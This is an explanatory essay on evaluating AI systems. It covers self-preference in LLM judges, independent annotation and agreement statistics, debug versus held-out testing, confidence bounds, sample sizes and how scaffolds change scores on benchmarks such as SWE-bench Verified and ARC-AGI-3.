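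In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the models' names from the judges removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of the preference must come from the answers themselves. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of related models' answers more easily. Adjusting for this cut their estimate of family preference by 61%, though they caution that this does not establish a cause.

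The order of the answers also affects the verdict. Awuni and colleagues' judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of the pairs when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results stops this effect from favoring either model, but it turns every reversed verdict into a tie and discards any real preference the judge had.

### Preference or shared mistakes

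Some reported self-preference may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge comparing its own wrong answer with a better one has, by definition, already failed the question. It may choose badly because the question is too hard for it.

One test of whether a judge prefers its own answers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better one and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so it had almost no preference for its own. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 62.0% and 42.7%, a real preference of 19.3 points.

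Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies would have reported, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% is an average across judges that differed widely. Some kept a self-preference of around 20 points, while GPT-4 favored other models' inferior news summaries over its own.

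This changes the explanation for much of the bias, but a judge that is merely uncertain can still distort a benchmark. Suppose a judge and a rival model each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with independent errors. The judge grades both sets of answers, accepting every correct answer and rejecting every wrong answer to a question it can solve. On the 200 questions it cannot solve, it accepts half of the wrong answers, whichever model gave them.

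All 200 of the judge's own wrong answers are to those questions, so it accepts 100 of them and gives itself 90%. Only 40 of the rival's wrong answers are to those questions, so the judge accepts 20 and gives the rival 82%. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues would correctly find no self-preference. But if the rival graded the judge's answers by the same rules, it would give them 82%, so a comparison between judges, like that of Awuni and colleagues, would show a lift of 8 points. The two studies can therefore both be right. Whichever explanation is correct, the 8 points are an error in the scores.

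### A procedure for independent annotation

The remedy for all three problems is *independent annotation*, in which people who have not seen the system's outputs and have no stake in its score write the labels. For the contract benchmark, it could work as follows:

1. Someone outside the team writes guidelines that define a correct answer, say how to handle ambiguous contracts and set the rules for partial credit. This happens before anyone involved has seen the assistant's answers. A rule written later, such as accepting a date that is off by a day, may suit the assistant's habits.
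2. Annotators see the question and the contract, with no suggestions from any model.
3. Two annotators label every item separately.
4. The organizer measures their agreement before they discuss anything. If it is low, the organizer clarifies the guidelines and has the items labelled again.
5. A third person settles the remaining disagreements without seeing any system's answers. If people also have to grade free-text answers after the run, the organizer removes the systems' names and shuffles the answers.
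6. Anyone who later looks for mistakes in the labels reviews agreements and disagreements in the same way, without knowing which is which. The organizer then re-scores every system with the corrected labels.

The team doesn't have to review everything in the last step. In the example of the 1,000 contracts, the assistant disagreed with 230 labels and agreed with 770. The team could review all 230 disagreements mixed with a random 77 of the agreements. It should find about one wrong label among the 77, which implies about ten among all 770. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, including those ten lowers the estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 81.0% to 80.0%. A larger sample would be better, because one error is too few for a reliable estimate.

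*DDx-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing neurological conditions from scans, used much of this procedure. At least two physicians independently labelled each of 211 cases, marking how important each scan was and the order in which to request the scans. Senior physicians settled the disagreements in all but 20 cases, which the developers left out of their experiments but kept in the published data. Excluding these cases probably makes the test easier, but it doesn't favor a particular model, because the developers excluded them based on the physicians' disagreements.

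The rubrics for grading diagnoses are less independent. GPT-5.2 drafted the template for each case, including its rubrics, and the physicians corrected the drafts. They found mistakes often enough that the developers warn against using such drafts unchecked. But correcting a draft may not give the same result as writing a rubric from scratch, as the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests.

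### What agreement between annotators can show

Two annotators will agree on some items by luck, especially if most items have the same answer. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = ( *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ ) / ( 1 − *p*ₑ )

Suppose two lawyers label 200 contracts for automatic renewal and agree on 180 of them, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each answers "yes" for 149 contracts, or 74.5%. If they had answered at random in these proportions, we would expect them to agree on 0.745² + 0.255², or 62%, of the contracts. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

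If each lawyer had instead answered "yes" for 190 contracts and they had still agreed on 180, chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa would be −0.05. Raw agreement would still be 90%, even though the two lawyers would never have answered "no" for the same contract.

High agreement means that the labels depend little on which annotator did the work, but they may still depend heavily on the system. Two annotators who accepted every suggestion from the same model would have a kappa of 1. Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions raise agreement scores for this reason. When their interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the overlap between those labels and the labels all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%. Guidelines written by someone who had studied the system's answers could also produce high agreement without making the labels independent of the system.

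Low agreement between annotators does not mean that their labels are biased. Awuni and colleagues used verdicts from two people who had a kappa of only 0.48 but did not know which models they were comparing. A direct way to check for influence is to show the model's suggestions to a random half of the annotators and compare their labels with the other half's, as Schroeder and colleagues did.

### The cost, and when a model may replace annotators

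Independent labels can take less time than assisted ones. In the New York experiment, unaided workers spent an average of 54 seconds per annotation, or about 15 hours in total for five people to label 200 quotes each. Workers with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, although part of the difference may be because they also had to rate the suggestions. The main demands of independent annotation are a second label for every item and experts' time. *DDx-TRACE* needed 430 physician annotations for its 211 cases.

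Having a model label every item by itself is much cheaper. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of when this is acceptable. The test requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items that they have labelled. It sets aside one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the remaining annotators on each item.

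Suppose the model agrees with the other annotators better than one annotator does on 15 of 100 items, worse on 12, and equally well on 73. Ties count for both, so the model scores 88% and the annotator 85%. Because human labels cost more, the test subtracts an allowance from the annotator's score. With an allowance of 10 points, the model beats this annotator if its 88% is significantly above 75%. It may replace human annotators if it beats at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one combination passed.

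A team that tries 24 combinations and keeps one that passes has selected it by its score, so the team should test that combination again on new items. The human annotators must also work without seeing the model's suggestions, or the model's outputs will match their labels because the suggestions influenced them.

Even then, the test compares the model with people, not with the system it will grade. A model from the same family as that system could pass the test and still miss the mistakes they share. A benchmark's developers should therefore choose a judge unrelated to any system they are testing, and have people label a random sample of items to check the judge's work.

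Developers often take only part of this precaution. *SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write reference descriptions of flaws in satellite images, had people check them, and used an unrelated model as the judge to reduce self-preference. But it also tested GPT-5.4, which is from the same family as the model that wrote the reference descriptions. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to generate questions about medical diagnosis. It found no measurable advantage for GPT-4.1 and still left it out of the comparison to be safe, but it included the related models GPT-4o and GPT-5.

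## What a diagnostic test can show and why it does not validate

A benchmark that lacks independence can still reveal faults. Suppose the contract team finishes tuning its assistant and then asks it when a lease ends. An amendment moved the date from March to September, but the assistant answers March. That answer is wrong whether the team drew the question at random, wrote it to make the assistant fail, or tried 500 others first.

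But claims about how often the assistant fails, or that it has no serious faults, also cover questions that nobody has tried, so they depend on how the team chose its test questions.

The team should still check that a failure is real, since the label may be wrong or the surrounding software may have truncated the contract text. But it can do this by examining that case, without knowing how anyone found it.

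A single failure is weak evidence about a rate, and it can count in the system's favor. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and we think the two rates are equally likely. In 520 prompts we would expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. If a tester sees exactly one, the probability of the lower rate rises to 87%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 prompts raises the probability of the higher rate to 61%. In both cases the tester has proved that the model can produce a harmful answer.

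### What a pass is worth

Suppose we think there is an even chance that the assistant meets its accuracy target, and then it passes a test. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass, if it meets the target) / P(pass, if it misses the target)

The table applies this to three tests with invented but plausible pass chances.

| Questions in the test | Pass chance if it meets the target | Pass chance if it misses | Probability it meets the target, after a pass | After a fail |
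|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn without regard to the assistant | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Mostly ones the team has seen it answer correctly | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| Mostly ones the team has seen it get wrong | 5% | 1% | 83% | 49% |

A pass on the first test multiplies the odds that the assistant meets its target by 4.5. A pass on the second multiplies them by only 1.09, because an assistant that misses its target would usually pass too. Failing the second test would lower those odds, but assistants rarely fail it.

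Failing the third test hardly changes the probability, because the team already knew that the assistant got those questions wrong. A pass would be impressive only if nobody had worked on the questions. Once the team has fixed those answers, the assistant will pass whether or not it meets its target, so the third test becomes much like the second.

### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers distinguish testing to find faults from testing to measure reliability. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the first *debug testing* and the second *operational testing*. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to make the program fail, so that programmers can fix it. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs that the program will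 receive in use, and waits for failures.

Debug testing can improve a program much more than operational testing. Suppose the assistant misreads handwritten dates, which come up in a share *q* of lawyers' questions. A tester who suspects this includes them in a larger share *d* of the test questions. If the team fixes the fault as soon as one test question exposes it, the expected failure rate after *T* questions is *q*(1 − *d*)^*T* with debug testing and *q*(1 − *q*)^*T* with operational testing. If *q* is 1%, *d* is 10% and the test has 50 questions, the expected failure rate falls to 0.005% with debug testing and 0.6% with operational testing.

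But 10% of the debug tester's questions would fail before the fix, compared with 1% of lawyers' questions. Frankl and colleagues write that the failure rate in debug testing bears "no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use. The tester chose *d* and may not know *q*.

Debug testing can also lead to repairs that barely improve reliability. A tester might find five faults that each affect one question in 100,000 and miss one that affects one in 50. Frankl and colleagues show that, for some programs, the method that finds the most failures leaves the program less reliable than another method would. They assume that testers notice every failure and that every fix works perfectly, which they admit is often unrealistic. They show that the better method depends on how well the tester's guesses match real use, but not which method is better in practice.

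Operational testing of extremely reliable software would almost never produce a failure, so debug testing is the only practical way to improve such software further. Even if debug testing succeeds, it cannot demonstrate the improvement. Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing can prove a program free of faults unless it covers every input.

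Many safety benchmarks for language models resemble debug tests. Kaur compared the prompts in two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

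### No failures in 60 cases

If the team draws 60 questions at random from the operational profile and the assistant answers all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of 60 correct answers is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%.

The *rule of three* simplifies this calculation. After *n* cases without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon cannot rule out a complication rate of nearly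 5%.

The bound applies only to the distribution the cases came from. If the team's 60 questions contain no scanned tables, a run with no failures puts no bound on how often the assistant fails on scanned tables. It therefore puts no useful bound on the assistant's overall failure rate at a law firm that works mostly from scans.

Suppose one of the 60 random questions fails. The exact 95% limit is then 7.7%. The team fixes the fault, reruns the same 60 questions and gets 60 correct answers. The rule of three would give a limit of 5%, but it does not apply to this rerun.

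A system that fails on 5% of lawyers' questions has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 questions in a new set. When the team reruns the original 60, the chance is close to 100%, because the system had already passed 59 and the team had just fixed its failure on the other. The chance would be just as high if the fix worked only for that question. The team can keep the original 7.7% limit on the failure rate if the fix broke nothing else, but the rerun does not lower it.

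Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied what to do after a test failure, using the real case of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. About 4,600 realistic demands from its simulator, run without a failure, would be enough. If a failure occurred, engineers would have to fix the fault before testing again.

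One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require another 4,600 clean demands. Littlewood and Wright objected that this ignores bad news, since an early failure suggests that the software may have other faults. Even if nobody fixed anything, software that could repeat the test indefinitely would eventually pass. They calculated how many further clean demands the software would need, counting everything that had happened so far:

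| First failure occurs on | Further clean demands required after the fix |
|---|---|
| Demand 1 | 6,634 |
| Demand 1,000 | 5,635 |
| Demand 2,033 | 4,602 |
| Demand 4,602 | 2,033 |

The total is always 6,635 demands. Littlewood and Wright assumed that all failure rates were equally likely at the start and that the fix added no new faults. The further demands must also be new draws from the simulator, so that a remaining fault has a chance to appear.

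### Why the timing of evidence might matter

A result's value depends on its history, even though the assistant's answer to a question is equally correct whether the team wrote the question in week 1 or week 14.

Philosophers have long debated a similar question, whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from known facts it was built to fit, or *accommodate*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute from the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought successful predictions carried special weight. John Stuart Mill replied that they mainly impressed the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the theory more credible.

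An example from the philosopher Patrick Maher illustrates the intuition behind predictivism. One person watches 99 coin flips, writes down the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most of us would trust only the second person about the last flip, although both have the same theory and the same evidence. The second person's success suggests a reliable method of prediction, while the first person has only recorded flips that had already happened.

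This example supports what philosophers call *weak predictivism*, the view that successful prediction matters because it is a sign of something else, such as a good method. *Strong predictivism* holds that prediction is better evidence in itself.

John Worrall shifted attention from when people learned a fact to how they used it. Evidence is *use-novel* for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if everyone already knew it. In one of Worrall's examples, physicists use the bright and dark bands from an experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands support that wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, suppose the contract team finds that its assistant does best on the 200 questions when it reads 12 pages at a time. The scores are a reason to prefer 12 pages to 8, but the team needs other evidence to show that the assistant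 works well for lawyers.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained the advantage of prediction through overfitting, which occurs when a theory fits the noise in its data as well as the pattern. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers after seeing all of it. If we can inspect both theories, we may be able to score each one by the Akaike criterion:

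log P(data, given the best-fitting version) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, so a theory loses points for flexibility. Once we have these scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if we don't know what the theories are or how Penny and Annie built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. A benchmark's readers are usually in that position. They cannot tell how much of a system's score is luck by inspecting its language model, prompts and code, so they have to rely on the history of the test.

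### Severe testing and the Bayesian reply

Deborah Mayo's account also makes the order of events secondary. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a *severe* test, meaning one that would probably have found the claim false if it were false.

A claim built from the data can still pass a severe test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who calculates and reports the average of a class's exam scores. The reported average was bound to match the scores, but a wrong average would not have matched them. By contrast, a researcher who compares many details of infants' upbringing with many later traits will find some strong correlations by chance. Reporting only those is not a severe test, because the search would probably have found some even if no real connection existed.

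The contract team's 82% score can be used to make either kind of claim. A post-hoc benchmark fully supports the claim that the assistant answered 82% of these 200 questions correctly, which is like the class average. The claim that the assistant answers 82% of lawyers' questions correctly has not passed a severe test, because the team could have chosen questions on which a worse assistant would have scored about the same.

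Many Bayesians reject Mayo's requirement. They hold that, once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data. This view is called the *likelihood principle*, and it implies that it doesn't matter whether someone thought of the hypothesis beforehand or what other results the experiment might have produced. Mayo replies that a researcher can nearly always find some hypothesis that fits the data well, so a good fit may be easy to get even when the hypothesis is false.

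This disagreement matters less for benchmarks than it first appears. The 82% and 52% in the earlier table come from an ordinary Bayesian calculation, and a Bayesian also has to account for how the team chose the questions. That choice affects how probable a pass was, so treating hand-picked questions as a random sample would give the wrong likelihoods.

When a test was built therefore matters mainly because it suggests whether the questions were chosen with the assistant in mind. Suppose a reader knows that the assistant passed but thinks it equally likely that the team used the first test or the second. The average chance of passing is then 94% if the assistant meets its target and 55% if it does not, so the pass raises the probability that it meets the target to 63%. If the reader learns that an outsider drew the questions without regard to the assistant, the probability rises to 82%, and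 also learning the test's date does not change it.

This also explains why it is wrong to misstate when evidence was gathered. *State of the field*, a paper on why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted a result she already had. The lie seems to weaken her evidence because she claims more support than she has. A developer who calls a reused test "held-out" misleads readers in the same way.

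Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodated data can have an advantage over predicted data because they are less likely to have been manipulated to suit the hypothesis. A team that writes a test for its own finished system has a similar motive to make the test easy.

### When an unsuccessful search for faults is evidence

Severity is also the best argument for giving some weight to debug testing. If a skilled tester would almost certainly have found serious faults in a bad system, finding none is good evidence that this system is not bad, even though the tester's questions do not represent real use.

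Kaur provides a way to calculate how strong the evidence is when a search finds no fault. Suppose a tester who spends a day attacking a contract assistant finds a serious fault in 90% of assistants that miss their target and 10% of those that meet it. If an assistant is initially thought equally likely to meet or miss its target, a day without finding a serious fault raises the probability that it meets the target to 90%. A fixed set of about 4,400 random prompts, all without a failure, would provide equally strong evidence that an assistant's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

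The percentage for good assistants matters as much as the one for bad assistants. If the tester also found a serious fault in 85% of good assistants, the same clean day would raise the probability to only 60%. A high success rate at breaking systems therefore doesn't show that a tester can tell good systems from bad ones.

These percentages are hard to know in practice. Kaur recommends measuring the first on a reference model known to have the problem, but notes that laboratories almost never report this figure. The second may be even harder to estimate. The day also counts as one trial, however many questions the tester asks, because each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. A post-hoc benchmark written by the team is a poor substitute for such a search because it tends to miss problems the team never noticed.

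### Diagnostic sets in language research

Language researchers have long built test sets to locate faults. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), researchers in the 1990s tried to build sets that covered linguistic phenomena exhaustively, while later sets tended to focus on a few.

*GLUE* (2018) introduced a collection of language tasks with a public leaderboard, and a separate diagnostic set. For each pair of sentences in the diagnostic set, the model has to say whether the second follows from the first. Its builders picked the pairs by hand to cover more than 30 phenomena in logic, word meaning, sentence structure and general knowledge. They offered the set "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool" and did not expect its scores to reflect overall performance.

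They also advised users to compare different models on the same category, but not to compare scores across categories. A model may do worse on negation than on word meaning only because the negation examples happen to be harder.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to test their suspicion that models were using shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This shortcut often gives the right answer, but "The lawyer advised the judge" does not follow from "The lawyer was advised by the judge". HANS contains many sentence pairs on which the shortcuts fail.

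*Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019) summarizes how four models performed on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs. The models scored about 50% overall but close to 0% on the pairs where it did not follow, because they answered "follows" almost every time.

This is strong evidence for the suspected fault, because models that understood the sentences would have done well on both halves. The 50% does not estimate accuracy on ordinary text, where such pairs are much less common. Overall accuracy is also not very useful for tracking repairs. When the parser paper added grammatical information to four models, their overall accuracy on HANS rose by only 1% to 3%, but their accuracy on the two halves became far more balanced.

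Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought debug testing to language models more directly. Their method, CheckList, gives testers a grid of abilities and kinds of test, and software that generates many cases from a template. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains the three kinds. For the contract assistant, they might look like this:

| Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|
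| Minimum functionality: simple cases of one ability | Find the end date in a one-page lease |
| Invariance: the answer should stay the same | Change the tenant's name and ask for the end date again |
| Directional expectation: the answer should change in a known way | Extend the lease by a year and check that the end date moves by a year |

The second and third kinds can expose a fault without a full answer key. If changing the tenant's name changes the end date, at least one of the answers is wrong.

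The team behind a commercial model for judging the tone of texts had already tested it extensively, but found new bugs when it used CheckList. In another study, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. These results from Ribeiro and colleagues are direct evidence that CheckList helps people find bugs, but the number of bugs does not show how often users of the commercial model would encounter them.

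### A diagnostic benchmark from 2026

Recent diagnostic benchmarks often cover longer pieces of work. *VEHBench* (Su, Luo and Hu, 2026) tested 12 models on designing small devices that turn vibrations into electricity. It divided the work into four stages: checking whether a design brief is complete and feasible, improving a design, recovering from a misleading history of earlier attempts, and choosing among finished designs. A program scores the answers by calculating the physics, so no human or language model has to judge them.

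Each stage had a different winner. The table gives the four winners' ranks among the 12 models.

| Model | Checking the brief | Improving a design | Recovering | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Hunyuan Hy3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

A single average would have hidden these differences. The errors within each stage also show what to fix. When checking briefs, the models on average went ahead 68% of the time when they should have stopped, and refused 9% of the time when they should have gone ahead. The first problem is therefore the one to work on, and making the models less cautious would probably be a mistake.

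Su and colleagues use their more detailed behavior profiles only for diagnosis, not for ranking. They also suggest that engineers could use the results to choose a different model for each stage, but that would require more evidence. The 763 tasks come from only 52 published designs, so many of them are related. The tasks would also have to resemble the engineers' own work, and the top-scoring model at each stage may owe part of its lead to luck.

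A diagnostic set must itself be checked before its error patterns can be interpreted. *ExBind* (2026) tests whether models can link what they see to the right executable action. It requires that simple programs relying only on wording or object type fail the targeted test, because a model could otherwise pass without this ability. The paper notes that these checks set only a minimum standard and do not rule out every shortcut.

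### Which claims a diagnostic set supports

The contract team could make several claims on the basis of its diagnostic questions, and they need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Does the diagnostic set support it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives the wrong end date for this lease. | Yes, once someone has checked the case. |
| Amendments cause it to make mistakes. | Yes, if it answers correctly when the same contracts have no amendment. |
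| A fault that the team fixed has not come back. | Yes, for the cases the team reruns. |
| It answers 82% of lawyers' questions correctly. | No. The team chose the mix of questions. |
| It is better than the rival product. | No. Another mix could reverse the order. |
| It is ready for lawyers to use. | No. This depends on failure rates and on what happens after a failure. |

The claim about amendments describes a pattern, so one failure is not enough to support it. In the original 200 questions, the assistant failed half of the 40 on amended clauses and a tenth of the other 160. But the team may have picked unusually difficult amendments. Asking about the same contracts with and without the amendment is a better test, because the two versions are otherwise alike. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of amendment the team thought of.

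The third claim describes a *regression check*, a rerun of old failures after each change to the system. Because language models can answer the same question differently each time, one clean run may be luck. If a fault appears in half of all runs, there is only about a 3% chance that five runs will all miss it.

The mix of questions can hide a difference between two systems as well as reverse their order. In an example from *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), two models nearly tie on a mostly easy benchmark but differ clearly on the harder questions a user cares about. A diagnostic set of mostly hard questions can exaggerate a difference that users would seldom notice.

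Readiness for use also depends on things the benchmark may not measure. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) reports simulated systems whose prediction intervals contained the true value 95% of the time for the quantity a benchmark measured, but only 10% of the time for a different quantity that mattered in deployment. These were controlled examples, so little can be inferred about real products from the size of the drop. But a law firm could face a similar problem if the team tested only whether the assistant finds the right date, when the firm also needs to know whether it warns lawyers that a date is disputed.

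### What happens once developers tune on it

A diagnostic set is meant to guide repairs, so developers will naturally tune the system on it. The failures it revealed still describe the old version, but for the new version the set becomes a regression check, and a rising score no longer shows how far the improvement extends beyond the set.

The sentence pairs in HANS come from templates, so a developer could generate thousands more and train a model on them. The model could then get a nearly perfect score on HANS whether it had learned how word order changes meaning or had only learned to recognize the templates. To find out which, someone would have to test it on sentences with other structures.

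In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), developers report testing their own AI agent for answering questions about business data. They had used their validation set repeatedly and predicted that scores would fall on a separate test. Five of the six systems scored lower on the test, including the main agent, whose accuracy fell by 20 points. The sixth gained 5 points.

Tuning probably does not explain the whole drop. A larger baseline model, which the developers had only prompted for answers, lost 17.5 points, which suggests that the test questions were harder. The developers had also removed a contaminated word list from the main agent before the test. They correctly predicted the direction of the change, but the comparison cannot show how many of the 20 points came from reusing the validation set.

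Developers can at least record when the status of a result changes. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has a frozen set of 68 tasks, along with rules for repairing the programs that grade them. If a repair changes what counts as correct, the maintainers should publish which results it affects and say whether they will withdraw the earlier scores, rerun the systems or mark the scores as diagnostic only.

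The contract team could also save half of its 40 diagnostic questions about amended clauses for validation, choosing them at random before anyone looks at the assistant's answers. The team would use the other 20 to find and fix faults, then run the repaired assistant once on the saved questions. A good result would be validation evidence for the narrow claim that the repairs work on the kind of amendment question this team writes. If the assistant did badly and the team used the saved questions for further repairs, the team would need new ones to check the next version.

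## How to build a held-out test

To support a claim about lawyers' questions in general, the contract team needs a *held-out test*, one whose items and results played no part in building or choosing the system. Most of the work comes before the run, because the results can influence any decision the team makes after seeing them.

1. **State the claim and the target population.** The contract team might claim that its assistant correctly answers more than 80% of the questions that lawyers at its client firms ask about leases and supply contracts. "Legal questions" would be too vague to sample from.
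2. **Freeze the system.** The team records the model version, prompts, tools, settings and code, and changes none of them until the run is over.
3. **Put the other decisions in writing.** These are the sampling rule, the metric, the pass mark, the rival systems and their settings, and the grounds for excluding an item. Someone outside the team keeps a dated copy.
4. **Draw and label the items.** An outsider draws them by the written rule, and annotators label them without seeing any system's answers.
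5. **Run the test once.** The plan already covers crashes and timeouts, for example by allowing three retries and then counting the answer as wrong.
6. **Report everything.** This includes the score and its margin of error, the rivals' scores, every excluded item, every earlier run on the same items and every departure from the plan.

"Once" means one planned evaluation, which may include several answers per item. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, between 8 and 32 times and average the scores. Averaging reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but 198 questions is still a small sample.

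The sampling rule needs the most thought. Questions that lawyers sent to their paralegals before they had the assistant would be better than questions from the assistant's log. The log depends on the system, because lawyers who find that the assistant misreads scans will stop sending it scans.

Benchmark builders often fail to write down the rule they actually used. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks and found that five had restrictions their documentation did not fully describe. One of them, ogbl-citation2, tests whether a system can predict which papers a given paper cites. It includes a 2019 paper only if at least six of that paper's references are also in the dataset.

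Exclusions matter because failed runs are rarely random. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, because of trouble with the computing setup. If a system solves 70% of those 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

### How many items to draw

Suppose the assistant scores 85% and the team wants to be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 80%. The one-sided lower bound is the score minus 1.645 standard errors, so the margin of 5 points has to cover 1.645 standard errors:

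*n* = 1.645² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 138

About 140 items are therefore enough if the system answers 85% of them correctly. This figure uses the normal approximation, which is slightly lenient here. Under an exact calculation, 170 correct answers out of 200 would pass but 119 out of 140 would not, although both are 85%.

The team also has to allow for bad luck, because an assistant with a true accuracy of 85% will score below 85% about half the time. The pass mark in the table is set by exact calculation so that an assistant with a true accuracy of 80% would pass less than 5% of the time.

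| Items | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 85% | Chance of passing if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 121 | 37% | 3% |
| 200 | 170 | 55% | 4% |
| 400 | 334 | 82% | 4% |

With 140 items, a team whose assistant really is good enough will more often fail than pass. It should draw about 400.

These figures assume one question per contract. If the outsider draws *m* questions from each contract, and results on the same contract have a correlation of ρ, the number of items must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five questions per contract and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and 400 items become 720.

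The number of items needed to compare the assistant with a rival depends on how often exactly one of the two systems is right. If that happens on 15% of the items and the assistant leads by 4 percentage points, the team needs about 250 items to be 95% confident that the lead is real. If it happens on 30% of the items, with the same lead, the team needs about 500.

### Freezing everything that affects the answers

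A model's name is not enough to identify a system, because scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The gaps on ARC-AGI-3 are larger. The benchmark is a set of small puzzle games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark, and its standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 in that setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

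OpenAI's staff were puzzled by the low score and looked for the cause. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model did much better when OpenAI's own software kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The foundation replied that official scores use one standardized approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair.

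By September the foundation was reporting both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the second setup, the "Provider Adapter", which uses the memory features that a model's developer built. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores of two later models.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
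| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The setup also affects which model scores highest. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table with one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, shows GPT-6.2 ahead, 100% to 97.72%.

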